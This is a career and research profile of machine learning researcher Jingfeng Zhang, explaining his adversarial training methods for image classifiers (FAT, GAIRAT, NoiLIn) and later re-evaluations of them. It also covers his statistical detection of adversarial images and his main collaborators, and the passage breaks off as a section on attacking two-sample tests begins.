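# Jingfeng Zhang's research career: from a Singapore doctorate to RIKEN AIP and Auckland

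## Doctoral research in Singapore, 2016–2020

Jingfeng Zhang is a machine learning researcher who works on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to classify inputs correctly even when someone has altered them to mislead it. Much of his work concerns adversarial training, which generates such inputs while a neural network is learning and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Zhang's homepage, whose latest news is from May 2024, dates the main stages of his career. The final entry below comes from NYU Abu Dhabi's undated staff profile, *Jingfeng Zhang*.

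- 2012–2016: Bachelor of Engineering, Taishan College, Shandong University, China
- 2016–2020: doctorate, School of Computing, National University of Singapore (NUS)
- 2021–2023: postdoctoral researcher, then research scientist, at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project of RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute (RIKEN AIP)
- In post by May 2024: lecturer in computer science, University of Auckland, and visiting scientist at RIKEN AIP
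- Undated: research associate, Center for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, NYU Abu Dhabi

Mohan Kankanhalli, a professor in the NUS School of Computing, supervised Zhang's doctorate and co-wrote the two papers described in this section. During the first two years, Zhang was a teaching assistant twice for the introductory course on artificial intelligence and once for a course on decision-making technologies. On his homepage, Zhang lists Hanshu Yan, another NUS doctoral student, as a close collaborator from September 2020. Zhang defended his thesis, "Robust Learning and Prediction in Deep Learning", on 5 December 2020 and received the degree that month.

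### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including birds, deer and trucks. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, a network with ordinary training correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, which is its standard accuracy. Its accuracy under attack, called robust accuracy, is 0.0%. A robust accuracy figure means little unless one knows which attack produced it.

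A perturbation bound, written ε, limits the attacker. For CIFAR-10 the usual bound is 8/255: no pixel value may move by more than about 3% of its range. Adversarial training in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, here "standard adversarial training", then sets a problem with two nested parts:

min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ within ε of xᵢ of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) ]

Here f is the model, xᵢ a training image, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The inner part looks for the altered image x′ on which the model does worst. The outer part adjusts the model to do better on these altered images.

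Researchers can't solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the original image or a point very near it, PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, PGD brings it back to that limit. PGD repeats this step a set number of times, which is the number in names like PGD-10 and PGD-20. Adversarial training is slow because every step requires a backward pass through the network.

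In *Adversarial Robustness* (2022), the notice for a job talk at Singapore Management University, Zhang gave adversarial training two purposes: to classify the data correctly, as ordinary training does, and to thicken the decision boundary (the border between the regions that a model assigns to different classes) so that no data lie near it. These aims can conflict. The network from Madry's group scores 87.14% in standard accuracy on RobustBench, more than seven points below the ordinary network. By 2019 some researchers were arguing that a model could gain robust accuracy only by giving up standard accuracy. Zhang's best-known doctoral paper disputes that view, but his first one on robustness dealt with a different problem.

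### Residual networks as Euler steps

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, started from the residual network, or ResNet, a common design for very deep networks. A ResNet consists of blocks. Each block computes a correction F to its input and adds it on, so that block n turns xₙ into xₙ + F(xₙ). Mathematicians had already noticed that this has the form of Euler's method for approximating the solution of a differential equation: compute the direction of travel at the current point, move a distance h that way, and repeat. An ordinary ResNet takes h = 1. Zhang and colleagues made h adjustable:

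xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h · F(xₙ)

In numerical analysis, a smaller step size approximates the true curve more closely. Zhang and co-authors asked whether a smaller step would also make a deep network better behaved.

Their argument about noise compares a clean input with a noisy one that differs from it by at most ε. If the corrections F for the two inputs differ by at most W in any block, each block widens the gap by at most hW, and after D blocks the gap is at most ε + hDW. For a network of 100 blocks, the bound is ε + 100W when h = 1 and ε + 10W when h = 0.1. The bound is loose because W does not shrink along with ε, so it allows a gap of hDW at the output even when the change to the input is minute. Nor can h fall indefinitely, because at h = 0, as they pointed out, the noise never grows but the network no longer transforms its input at all.

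During training, networks learn from gradients, which pass backwards through the blocks and can explode in a very deep network. Zhang and colleagues also showed that the gradient grows by a factor of at most (√d + hW)^D, where d is the number of features and W now limits how sharply a block responds to its input. This bound is even looser. When h = 0, the true factor is 1, but the formula gives (√d)^D, an enormous number. The evidence for a small h therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

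The experiments compared a step size h of 0.1 with one of 1 on images from CIFAR-10 and news texts from AG-NEWS. As the networks became deeper, accuracy fell with h = 1 but held steady or rose with h = 0.1. In a 218-layer network, the second layer's weights averaged 51.12 and 105.63 in two runs with h = 1, against 4.54 and 4.10 with h = 0.1. Without batch normalization, a common technique for steadying training, two of five runs of a 110-layer network failed at h = 1. Networks were also trained on noisy data, with random noise on the pixels or random changes to the letters, and tested on clean data. The smaller step gave higher accuracy at every noise level. The best h was about 0.1 for image networks of 110 and 218 layers, and anything from 0.1 to 2 for one of 20 layers. Reducing h to 0.001 lowered accuracy.

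"Robustness" in this paper meant both stable training and tolerance of data that differ from the training data. None of the experiments involved an attacker, so they did not test adversarial examples, which push a network in close to the worst direction rather than a random one.

Chu, Wei and Zhao later tested small steps against adversarial examples in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020). They trained eleven 56-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, with h running from 1 down to one ten-billionth, and found no obvious robustness at any setting. With the smallest steps, the networks hardly learned, and accuracy was low even on clean images. The test was harsh in that its smallest perturbation bound was 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But it was milder in using a single-step attack, which Chu and colleagues computed on a different network,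 and that normally makes an attack weaker. A small benefit at 8/255 remains possible, but neither paper demonstrates one.

### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang turned to adversarial attacks in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, a paper at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) attributed the loss of standard accuracy to the inner maximization of the min-max problem. Standard adversarial training always searches for the altered image that most increases the model's loss. Early in training, when the decision boundary is still poor, ten steps of PGD can carry an image of a deer far across it, in among the birds. The model must then learn to classify that point as a deer while still classifying the real birds around it as birds. They called this "cross-over mixture". To demonstrate it, they trained a small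 network on the birds and deer of CIFAR-10 and plotted the output of its seventh layer. The two classes formed separate clusters for clean images but mixed together for PGD-20 images. They stayed largely apart when PGD stopped at the first misclassification.

Their remedy, friendly adversarial training (FAT), keeps the outer half of the problem and changes the inner one. Among the altered images within ε that the model gets wrong by a margin of at least ρ, FAT picks the one with the lowest loss:

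minimise ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′ within ε of x, subject to ℓ(f(x′), y) − minₖ ℓ(f(x′), k) ≥ ρ

The second term in the condition is the loss for the label k that the model predicts. The condition therefore requires the model to predict a wrong label whose loss is at least ρ lower than the correct label's. If the search finds no image that meets the condition, FAT trains on a high-loss image that the model still classifies correctly, as standard adversarial training would.

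Zhang and colleagues also proved that an objective of this kind gives an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which is the probability that some altered version of an input fools the model. The bound holds because the loss functions are at least 1 on any misclassified input, so even the mildest successful attack counts as a full error. It is tighter than a bound that uses the worst attack. A tighter bound does not by itself make a trained network more robust, so robustness has to be judged from the accuracies.

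In practice, FAT approximates a solution to the new inner problem by running PGD and stopping early. A parameter, τ (tau), sets how many more steps PGD takes after the model first makes a mistake.

With τ = 0, the search stops at step 4 and the model trains on that image. With τ = 1, PGD takes one more step, and the model trains on the resulting image, which it usually misclassifies with slightly more confidence. Standard adversarial training corresponds to τ = 10, where PGD uses steps 5 to 10 to raise the loss on an image the model already misclassifies. The three settings require four, five and ten gradient computations. In one of the paper's set-ups, α is 0.007 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, so no pixel can have changed by more than 0.028 by step 4, and a pixel that keeps changing in the same direction reaches the limit at step 5. The later steps mostly search for a combination of changes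 that raises the loss further within the same limits.

If the model withstands all ten steps, τ has no effect, so FAT comes to resemble standard adversarial training as the model improves. Zhang and his co-authors counted gradient computations during training and found that the average rose from epoch to epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), because PGD needed more steps to cause a mistake. They compared this to curriculum learning, in which a model moves from easy tasks to hard ones. Two earlier methods, curriculum adversarial training (CAT) and dynamic adversarial training (DAT), also raised the difficulty gradually, but their users had to decide when to raise it, whereas in FAT this depends on the model's errors.

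On an 18-layer ResNet, FAT also tolerated larger perturbations in training than standard adversarial training, which broke down once the training bound rose above about 0.06 (roughly 15/255). With τ = 3, FAT too began to decline above 0.09. This fits the explanation that the classes mix more as PGD takes more steps beyond the first mistake.

### The evidence on accuracy and robustness

The main comparison used WRN-32-10, a large, wide residual network, on CIFAR-10. It covered three attacks: PGD-20, the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which uses a different loss. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for the three older training methods from the 2019 paper on DAT and followed its evaluation procedure.

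| Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | FGSM (%) | C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30 | 45.80 | 56.10 | 46.80 |
| CAT | 77.43 | 46.06 | 57.17 | 42.28 |
| DAT | 85.03 | 48.70 | 63.53 | 47.27 |
| FAT, training bound 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 65.52 | 46.82 |
| FAT, training bound 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 65.94 | 48.65 |

The authors concluded that a model can have adversarial robustness "without compromising the natural generalization". Their results support a narrower claim. At 8/255, FAT gained two points of standard accuracy over standard adversarial training, but its gain of 0.33 points under PGD-20 is smaller than the standard deviation between its own runs (0.41). At 16/255, it gained four points under PGD-20 and lost 0.3 in standard accuracy. Both results improve on standard adversarial training, but moving from the first to the second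 trades standard accuracy for robust accuracy, and even the higher standard accuracy, 89.34%, is well short of what ordinary training achieves.

The same trade-off appears when FAT is combined with TRADES, a 2019 method that penalises a model for changing its prediction when an attacker changes the input. Against the stronger of two published TRADES settings, the combination at 8/255 gained 1.68 points of standard accuracy and lost 0.63 under PGD-20. At 16/255 it lost 0.53 points of standard accuracy and gained 0.51 under PGD-20. In the paper's experiments on τ, too, standard accuracy fell as τ increased, while robust accuracy rose until about τ = 2 and then levelled off. Zhang and his co-authors wrote that τ "helps manage this trade-off", which is hard to reconcile with having removed it. Zhang still presented the work as a challenge to "the common belief of the inherent tradeoff" in slides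 for a talk at Wuhan University in July 2021.

Later evaluations used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which use the model's gradients and others only its outputs. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, AutoAttack lowered almost all the robust accuracies reported in earlier publications. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) retested FAT's early stopping on an 18-layer ResNet, using three schedules for raising τ during training and otherwise identical settings. Standard accuracy rose from 82.52% to between 85.67% and 86.56%. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than a percentage point from 53.58%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to between 45.96% and 46.60%.

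This is the cleanest test of the claim, since only the early stopping changed, and the result counts against the claim. The gain in standard accuracy had appeared to involve no loss of robustness partly because robustness was measured with the same family of attack that the model had trained on. Gaining three or four points of standard accuracy while losing about two of robust accuracy may still be worthwhile for some uses, and FAT achieves this with less computation. Pang and colleagues also criticised the field more broadly. Weight decay, a routine setting that keeps a network's weights small, could alone shift robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is larger than the differences between many published methods. That is a reason for caution about the table above, whose rows come from different research groups.

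On RobustBench, the entry for the FAT paper has 84.52% standard accuracy and 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its network is a WRN-34-10, the type used in the paper for FAT combined with TRADES, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for plain FAT. TRADES alone has nearly the same scores (84.92% and 53.08%). So does a 2020 entry with a wider network (85.34% and 53.42%), from a study of overfitting that recommended stopping standard adversarial training before robust accuracy starts to decline.

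The FAT paper ranks 64th on a version of the leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. The leading model reaches 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so an attacker can still defeat it on about a quarter of the test images. Its standard accuracy is only about a point below that of the ordinary network. The loss of standard accuracy that comes with robustness has therefore shrunk considerably, though the leading model is a much larger network than FAT used and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

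Work on FAT also connected Zhang with RIKEN AIP, his next employer. According to a note on the paper's first page, he did preliminary work for it during an internship there. Two of his co-authors, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama, worked at the institute, and a third, Bo Han, was affiliated with it alongside his post in Hong Kong. Han had already given RIKEN AIP as his address on the 2019 ResNet paper. When Zhang moved to the institute in 2021, he joined Sugiyama's team.

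## Research posts at RIKEN AIP, 2021–2023

Masashi Sugiyama leads Zhang's new team, the Imperfect Information Learning Team. He has directed the institute since 2016, according to RIKEN AIP, and has been a professor at the University of Tokyo since 2014. Many machine learning methods assume a large set of correctly labelled examples. The team develops methods for cases where labels are wrong or missing, or where there is little data of any kind. In a poster on the team's work, *Imperfect Information Learning Team*, Sugiyama (2022) counted adversarial attacks as another form of imperfect information. At the time the team had five members: Sugiyama, the research scientist Gang Niu, and three postdoctoral researchers, including Zhang.

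The team's March 2023 poster still lists Zhang as a postdoctoral researcher, but *Zhang Jingfeng*, a record at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists him as a research scientist in 2023. His promotion therefore probably came near the end of his stay.

### Why some training images should count for more

With FAT, Zhang had tried to raise standard accuracy without losing robust accuracy. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced his next method, GAIRAT, which was meant instead to raise robust accuracy while keeping standard accuracy. Zhang presented the paper in May 2021 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where it was one of the few selected for a talk.

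The argument starts from a network's capacity, roughly how complicated a pattern it can fit. An 18-layer ResNet has more than enough capacity to fit every training image in CIFAR-10 under ordinary training, but not under adversarial training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks of several sizes for 100 epochs and found that the networks hardly reached zero error on the adversarial examples. Adding many more parameters reduced the error only slightly. With a perturbation bound of 16/255, the 18-layer network struggled to fit even the unaltered images.

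Their explanation was that ordinary training has to fit only the images themselves, while adversarial training has to produce the right label for every altered version an attacker is allowed to make. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker can change all of them at once. The altered versions therefore fill a 3,072-dimensional region around each image, and keeping the prediction constant across that region uses up the model's capacity.

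If capacity is scarce, it makes sense to use it on the images that determine the decision boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues called images near the boundary "attackable" and images far from it "guarded". During standard adversarial training, the number of guarded images grows, with a jump when the learning rate (the size of each update to the network) first drops. Most of the training then goes into examples the network already classifies correctly. They blamed this for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test images peaks during training and then declines.

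Ordinary training already gives hard examples more influence because they have larger losses. In adversarial training, however, the model learns from examples chosen for their high loss, so it learns to reduce those losses. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argued that the size of the loss then becomes a poor guide to which images matter, and that the training method has to weight them explicitly.

### From step counts to weights

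GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary by counting PGD steps. The count, κ (kappa), is the number of steps that PGD needs before the model misclassifies the image. An image that the model gets wrong before any attack has κ = 0. An image that withstands all K steps has κ = K. Multiplying κ by the step size α gives a rough distance. Unlike FAT, GAIRAT lets PGD finish. It trains on the final image and uses κ only to set that image's weight:

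ω = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so ω lies between 0 and 1. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image with κ = 0 has weight (1 + tanh 5)/2, or about 0.99995. At κ = 5 the expression inside tanh is zero and the weight is 0.5. At κ = 10 the weight is (1 + tanh(−5))/2, about 0.00005.

| κ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before normalisation | 0.99995 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

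The formula thus gives most values of κ a weight close to either 0 or 1. GAIRAT then divides each weight by the total for the batch, the group of images used in one update. In a batch with ten images at κ = 0 and ninety at κ = 10, the ninety guarded images would together have about 0.04% of the total weight.

The parameter λ sets the midpoint of the switch, which is at κ = 4 when λ = −1. A very large λ gives all images equal weight, as in standard adversarial training. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, a lower λ gave higher robust accuracy under PGD-20 but lower standard accuracy. GAIRAT also starts with a "burn-in" period of equal weights, because distances from the boundary are not very informative until the network has learned a reasonable one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues described the formula as a heuristic and left the best choice of weights as an open question.

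### Results under PGD

The main experiments used WRN-32-10, the same type of wide residual network as in the FAT paper, on CIFAR-10. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD with five random starting points and 40 steps from each. The figures are medians of five runs, taken at the point in training where each network did best under PGD-20.

| Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD+ (%) |
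|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| GAIR-FAT (both combined) | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 |

GAIRAT gained almost six points under PGD-20 and lost 1.2 points in standard accuracy. At the end of training, after robust overfitting had set in, its lead under PGD-20 was seven points (53.76% against 46.73%). GAIR-FAT improved on standard adversarial training in all three columns, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conjectured from these results that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inevitable.

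Adding the weights to TRADES, on a slightly larger network, raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 56.43% to 63.32%. The gain was only 2.4 points under PGD+, a stronger version of the same attack, and that large a drop is a reason to try other attacks.

### Re-evaluations under other attacks

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues tested GAIRAT in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (March 2021), two months before Zhang's ICLR talk. They retrained it with the published code and made one change to the PGD attack, multiplying the classifier's logits (its scores for each class) by ten before they were converted into probabilities. The scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the probabilities more extreme, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class closest to overtaking the right one.

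With scaled logits, GAIRAT's accuracy fell from the published 53.76% to 43.89%. The same scaling weakened the attack against standard adversarial training and FAT, which did worst with unscaled logits. If each method faces the scaling that hurts it most, GAIRAT is about three points below standard adversarial training. That gap is less certain than the ten-point fall because the 46.73% baseline for standard adversarial training comes from the GAIRAT paper rather than a new test.

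Hitaj and colleagues attributed the fall to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients guide PGD badly, so PGD misses adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation bound. Running PGD for more steps doesn't necessarily help. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had tried up to 100 steps and found that accuracy levelled off, but this can also happen when the attack is stuck at a poor solution.

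A second criticism came from *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), by Wang, Liu and colleagues, who included the GAIRAT co-authors Bo Han, Niu and Sugiyama. It found two faults in step counts, one of which is that κ depends on the path PGD happens to take. In one example, PGD stalled after about 14 steps and had not fooled the model after 50, so the image counted as highly robust. A version with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the model at about the point where ordinary PGD had stalled.

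The other fault is that κ can take only a few values. With K = 10, an image that the model first misclassifies at the tenth step has the same κ as one it never misclassifies, and GAIRAT gives both almost no weight. Wang and colleagues replaced κ with a probabilistic margin, the model's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any wrong class. This margin varies continuously, and an image's weight falls as its margin grows. They tested their method, MAIL, on WRN-32-10, both with standard adversarial training (MAIL-AT) and with TRADES (MAIL-TRADES).

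| Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | PGD-100 (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.80 | 49.43 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| GAIRAT | 86.30 | 58.74 | 45.57 | 40.30 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.83 | 58.86 | 51.26 | 47.10 |
| TRADES | 86.36 | 54.88 | 56.18 | 53.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.00 | 57.40 | 56.20 | 53.90 |

Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT is eight points worse than standard adversarial training. The better measure recovers most of that loss, which supports the criticism of κ. But MAIL-AT also remains below standard adversarial training, so κ can't be the only problem. Concentrating on images near the boundary seems to produce robustness that is partly specific to PGD, however one measures the distance. Only the combination with TRADES is ahead under AutoAttack, by half a point, and it loses more than two points of standard accuracy. In a 2022 poster presenting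 both papers, Sugiyama called GAIRAT's measure of closeness "not reliable".

### The reply and the trade-off conjecture

The final version of the GAIRAT paper does not cite Hitaj and colleagues, but Zhang and his co-authors conceded in its conclusion that the method "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". They argued that nobody can expect training against one attack to protect a model against all the others, and left training against several attacks for future work.

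This is only a partial answer, because standard adversarial training also uses PGD alone, yet in tests by Wang and colleagues its accuracy is only one point lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, while GAIRAT's is 18 points lower. Hitaj and colleagues also used PGD for their attack, with one constant changed.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did report a better result under AutoAttack in an appendix. They modified robust self-training, a method that uses 500,000 additional images, and reached 59.64% accuracy against 59.53% for the original, a gain of only about a tenth of a point. The modified method trains on two altered versions of each image, giving the PGD version weight ω and the C&W version weight 1 − ω. A guarded image therefore keeps its full weight, and only the mix of attacks changes, so the result is little evidence of whether a network should give guarded images less weight.

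The conjecture is about what is possible, so one method's failure cannot refute it. But the paper's evidence for it is now weak, because GAIRAT has lower standard accuracy and lower accuracy under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training, and GAIR-FAT's advantage was measured only with PGD.

Theoretical work cited by Zhang and his co-authors, in which unlimited data removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, offers better support. So does a study they cited showing that the classes in common image collections are well separated, as does the progress on RobustBench with larger networks and synthetic images. The difficulty persists in practice, though, and HEP Journals' *ProbsCut* (2026), an announcement of a new training method, still described balancing accuracy and robustness as a challenge.

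Later results better support the paper's claim about capacity. When Wang and colleagues replaced an 18-layer ResNet with the larger WRN-32-10, standard adversarial training's standard accuracy rose from 84.86% to 87.80%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.90% to 48.46%.

### Training with wrong labels

Zhang's next approach to robust overfitting, NoiLIn, was closer to the team's main subject. It deliberately adds wrong labels, or label noise, which researchers usually treat as a defect that makes a model worse. Zhang, Xilie Xu and others published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2022.

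Zhang (2023) described the procedure in *Discouraging adversarial attacks through improving the adversarial training*. At the start of each epoch, NoiLIn changes the labels of a randomly chosen share of the training images, then runs an ordinary method of adversarial training on the altered set. It then checks robust accuracy on separate validation images and raises the share of wrong labels if that accuracy has fallen. At a rate of 10%, for example, 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have a wrong label. The wrong labels change each epoch, so the network has no fixed set of errors to memorise.

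GAIRAT and NoiLIn both address the same decline in robust accuracy, but NoiLIn doesn't need to estimate an image's distance from the boundary, so it avoids the problems with κ. According to Zhang, NoiLIn works with various adversarial training methods and either preserves or improves their robustness throughout training.

### Grants, award and talks

NoiLIn was part of a project that the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funded from October 2021 to June 2023 under ACT-X, a programme for early-career researchers. Zhang's 2023 report was the project's final account and had the same title. The project started from the weaknesses that had occupied Zhang since FAT: limited gains in robustness, robust overfitting and lost standard accuracy.

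Another method from the project, Synergy-of-Experts, addressed the capacity problem by dividing the work among several models. It trains each model to handle inputs on which the others are vulnerable, then selects one model to make the prediction. One correct model can therefore be enough if the method selects it, whereas in an ordinary ensemble, which combines the models' predictions, a wrong majority can outvote a correct model.

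Zhang also took adversarial training beyond image classification, in two case studies:

- **Image denoising.** Networks that remove noise from photographs turned out to be vulnerable to noise designed to mislead them. Zhang and his co-authors trained denoisers on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary noise. They reported that this also helped with real camera noise that the networks had not met in training.
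- **Two-sample tests.** Scientists use these tests to judge whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. In 2021 Zhang had helped to adapt such a test to detect adversarial examples. The 2022 work showed that an attacker can make two-sample tests fail, and proposed a defence.

JST's *研究課題別事後評価結果* (2023), the agency's evaluation of the finished project, praised the range of problems and the quality of the ideas. It also credited the work with a large impact on society, but as evidence it cited publication at leading conferences, which shows standing among researchers more than use outside research. Zhang wrote that he was satisfied with the results and hoped they would help ordinary people trust AI.

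In March 2022 Zhang won an early-career grant from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science for "Adversarial robustness meets imperfect training set", a project that combined his specialism with the team's. The NII record lists him as principal investigator. Its keywords include corrupted labels and poisoning attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input to a trained model.

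He also received RIKEN's Ohbu Award that spring. According to RIKEN AIP (2022), the award goes to about 50 young researchers and technicians with exemplary results. In July, according to Zhang in *News*, a RIKEN programme with Kyushu University accepted a proposal on the reliability of semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training data have labels. He co-led the project and presented a poster on it in Kobe that November.

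The titles of his talks show a similar widening of interests. In 2021 he spoke in Beijing, Hangzhou and Wuhan, mostly on recent advances in adversarial robustness. In *Adversarial Training* (Zhang, 2022), a talk for Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, he presented his programme as three improvements to adversarial training and two case studies of its use. By early 2023 many of his talks were about applications, including those in Lausanne, Singapore and Hanoi. In his final report to JST, he said he next wanted to study the robustness of foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many tasks.

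## Four long-running collaborators and their joint work

Zhang wrote most of the papers described so far with one or more of four people. Bo Han and Gang Niu were researchers at RIKEN AIP when he began working with them. Xilie Xu and Jianing Zhu were undergraduates he advised. The table shows the number of their joint papers with Zhang in ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning publications.

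| Collaborator | Joint papers | Years | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo Han | 13 | 2019–2025 | Associate professor, Hong Kong Baptist University |
| Gang Niu | 11 | 2020–2025 | Senior research scientist, RIKEN AIP |
| Xilie Xu | 9 | 2020–2025 | Doctoral student, NUS (2024) |
| Jianing Zhu | 3 | 2021–2022 | Postdoctoral fellow, University of Texas at Austin |

### Careers and present posts

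According to Hong Kong Baptist University, Han was a research intern at RIKEN AIP in 2018–2019 while finishing a doctorate at the University of Technology Sydney. He stayed as a postdoctoral fellow until 2020, which explains the RIKEN address on the 2019 ResNet paper. He now directs the Trustworthy Machine Learning and Reasoning Group at Hong Kong Baptist University and is a visiting scientist in Sugiyama's team. He listed the same posts in an interview for the IEEE Computer Society's *Computing's Top 30* (2026).

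Niu completed his doctorate under Sugiyama in 2013, then worked at Baidu and the University of Tokyo. He became a research scientist at RIKEN AIP in April 2018, gained a permanent position in October 2020, and has been a senior research scientist since April 2023. He was therefore on the staff throughout Zhang's time there.

Zhang lists Xu as an advisee from April 2019, when Zhang was still a doctoral student. Xu was then at Taishan College, where Zhang had earned his undergraduate degree. Shandong University gave Xu's undergraduate thesis an award in 2021, according to the *Academic Service* page on Xu's website. Xu then began a doctorate at NUS under Kankanhalli, Zhang's former supervisor, and was a teaching assistant for Kankanhalli's multimedia course in 2024. Xu's current position is unconfirmed.

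Zhang advised Zhu from March 2020 to December 2022. During that time Zhu finished a degree at Sichuan University and became Han's doctoral student in Hong Kong. Zhu also interned at RIKEN AIP with Niu and Sugiyama. Zhu's thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning for Out-of-distribution Data* (2025), is about inputs unlike those a model has trained on, though its keywords still include adversarial training. Zhu received the doctorate in June 2025 and moved to Austin that September.

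### Joint papers and author marks

Ten papers in the index have both Han and Niu as co-authors, including all three that Zhu co-authored. Only two of Xu's nine papers with Zhang, FAT and NoiLIn, also have Han or Niu as a co-author. Kankanhalli co-authored six of the other seven.

The counts are minimums because the index omits most journals. Zhang lists four journal papers missing from it: two with Han, one with Niu and one with Xu. The index also lacks a 2021 preprint with Zhu about adversarial training on wrong labels. However, Han's count of 13 includes one workshop paper.

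On FAT and NoiLIn, Zhang is listed first and Xu second, with a mark for equal contribution. On their three joint papers from 2022 and 2023, Xu is first and Zhang second, again marked as equal contributors, and Zhang is the corresponding author. The change may reflect a student taking over the lead while Zhang moved towards supervision.

Such marks cannot show who had an idea, proved a theorem or ran an experiment. The code for those three papers is in Xu's online account, and the code for the distillation paper described below is in Zhu's. The students probably did much of the programming, but the name on an account is weak evidence of who wrote the code.

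### Detecting adversarial data with a statistical test

With Han and Niu, Zhang also worked on detecting adversarial data, which is a different aim from training a model to resist them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, studied a two-sample test based on this quantity:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here k is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two images are. X and X′ are random images from one set, Y and Y′ are random images from the other, and E denotes an average. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when images resemble others in their own set more than images in the other set. The test reports a difference when MMD exceeds what chance would readily explain, using a threshold meant to give false alarms 5% of the time.

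In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had found that this test usually failed to tell adversarial images from natural ones. Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced it to how researchers had used the test. Earlier studies had applied a simple Gaussian kernel to raw pixels, and such a kernel needs many images to detect a subtle difference. Gao and colleagues instead applied the kernel to the output of a classifier's second-to-last layer, where adversarial and natural images differ greatly. They also tuned the kernel, which the earlier studies had not done, to maximise MMD² divided by its standard deviation. This ratio largely determines how often the test detects a real difference.

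The remaining fault concerned false alarms. The usual way to set the threshold is to shuffle images between the two sets many times, which assumes the images are independent. That assumption fails if an attacker makes several adversarial images from one photograph. Gao and colleagues instead used the "wild bootstrap", which estimates chance variation by multiplying the data by correlated random numbers and remains valid under this kind of dependence.

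They tested the method, SAMMD, against six attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation bounds from 6/255 to 20/255. In each run they tuned the kernel on 500 natural and 500 adversarial images, then applied the test to 100 random subsets of the remaining images. SAMMD had a higher detection rate than six existing tests. Its false-alarm rate was 5.3% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the intended 5%. A run took about 12.5 seconds, compared with 47.3 seconds for an earlier test that trains a deep network as its kernel.

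SAMMD tests a whole set of images at once, so a buyer can use it to detect that someone has tampered with a batch of labelled images, but not to identify the altered ones. Gao and colleagues also tried images designed to evade the test, and these did not succeed. However, they designed the images against a kernel with fixed settings, whereas SAMMD retunes its kernel on each new batch. Attacks designed with the retuning in mind would be a more demanding check of the method.

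Gao, Feng Liu and Zhang are marked as equal contributors to this paper, and Han, Niu and Tongliang Liu are the corresponding authors. Zhang lists Gao as an advisee who was a research assistant with Han at the time.

### Attacking and defending the tests

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether the tests themselves could withstand an attacker. Feng Liu and Sugiyama were coauthors again, but Han and Niu were not.

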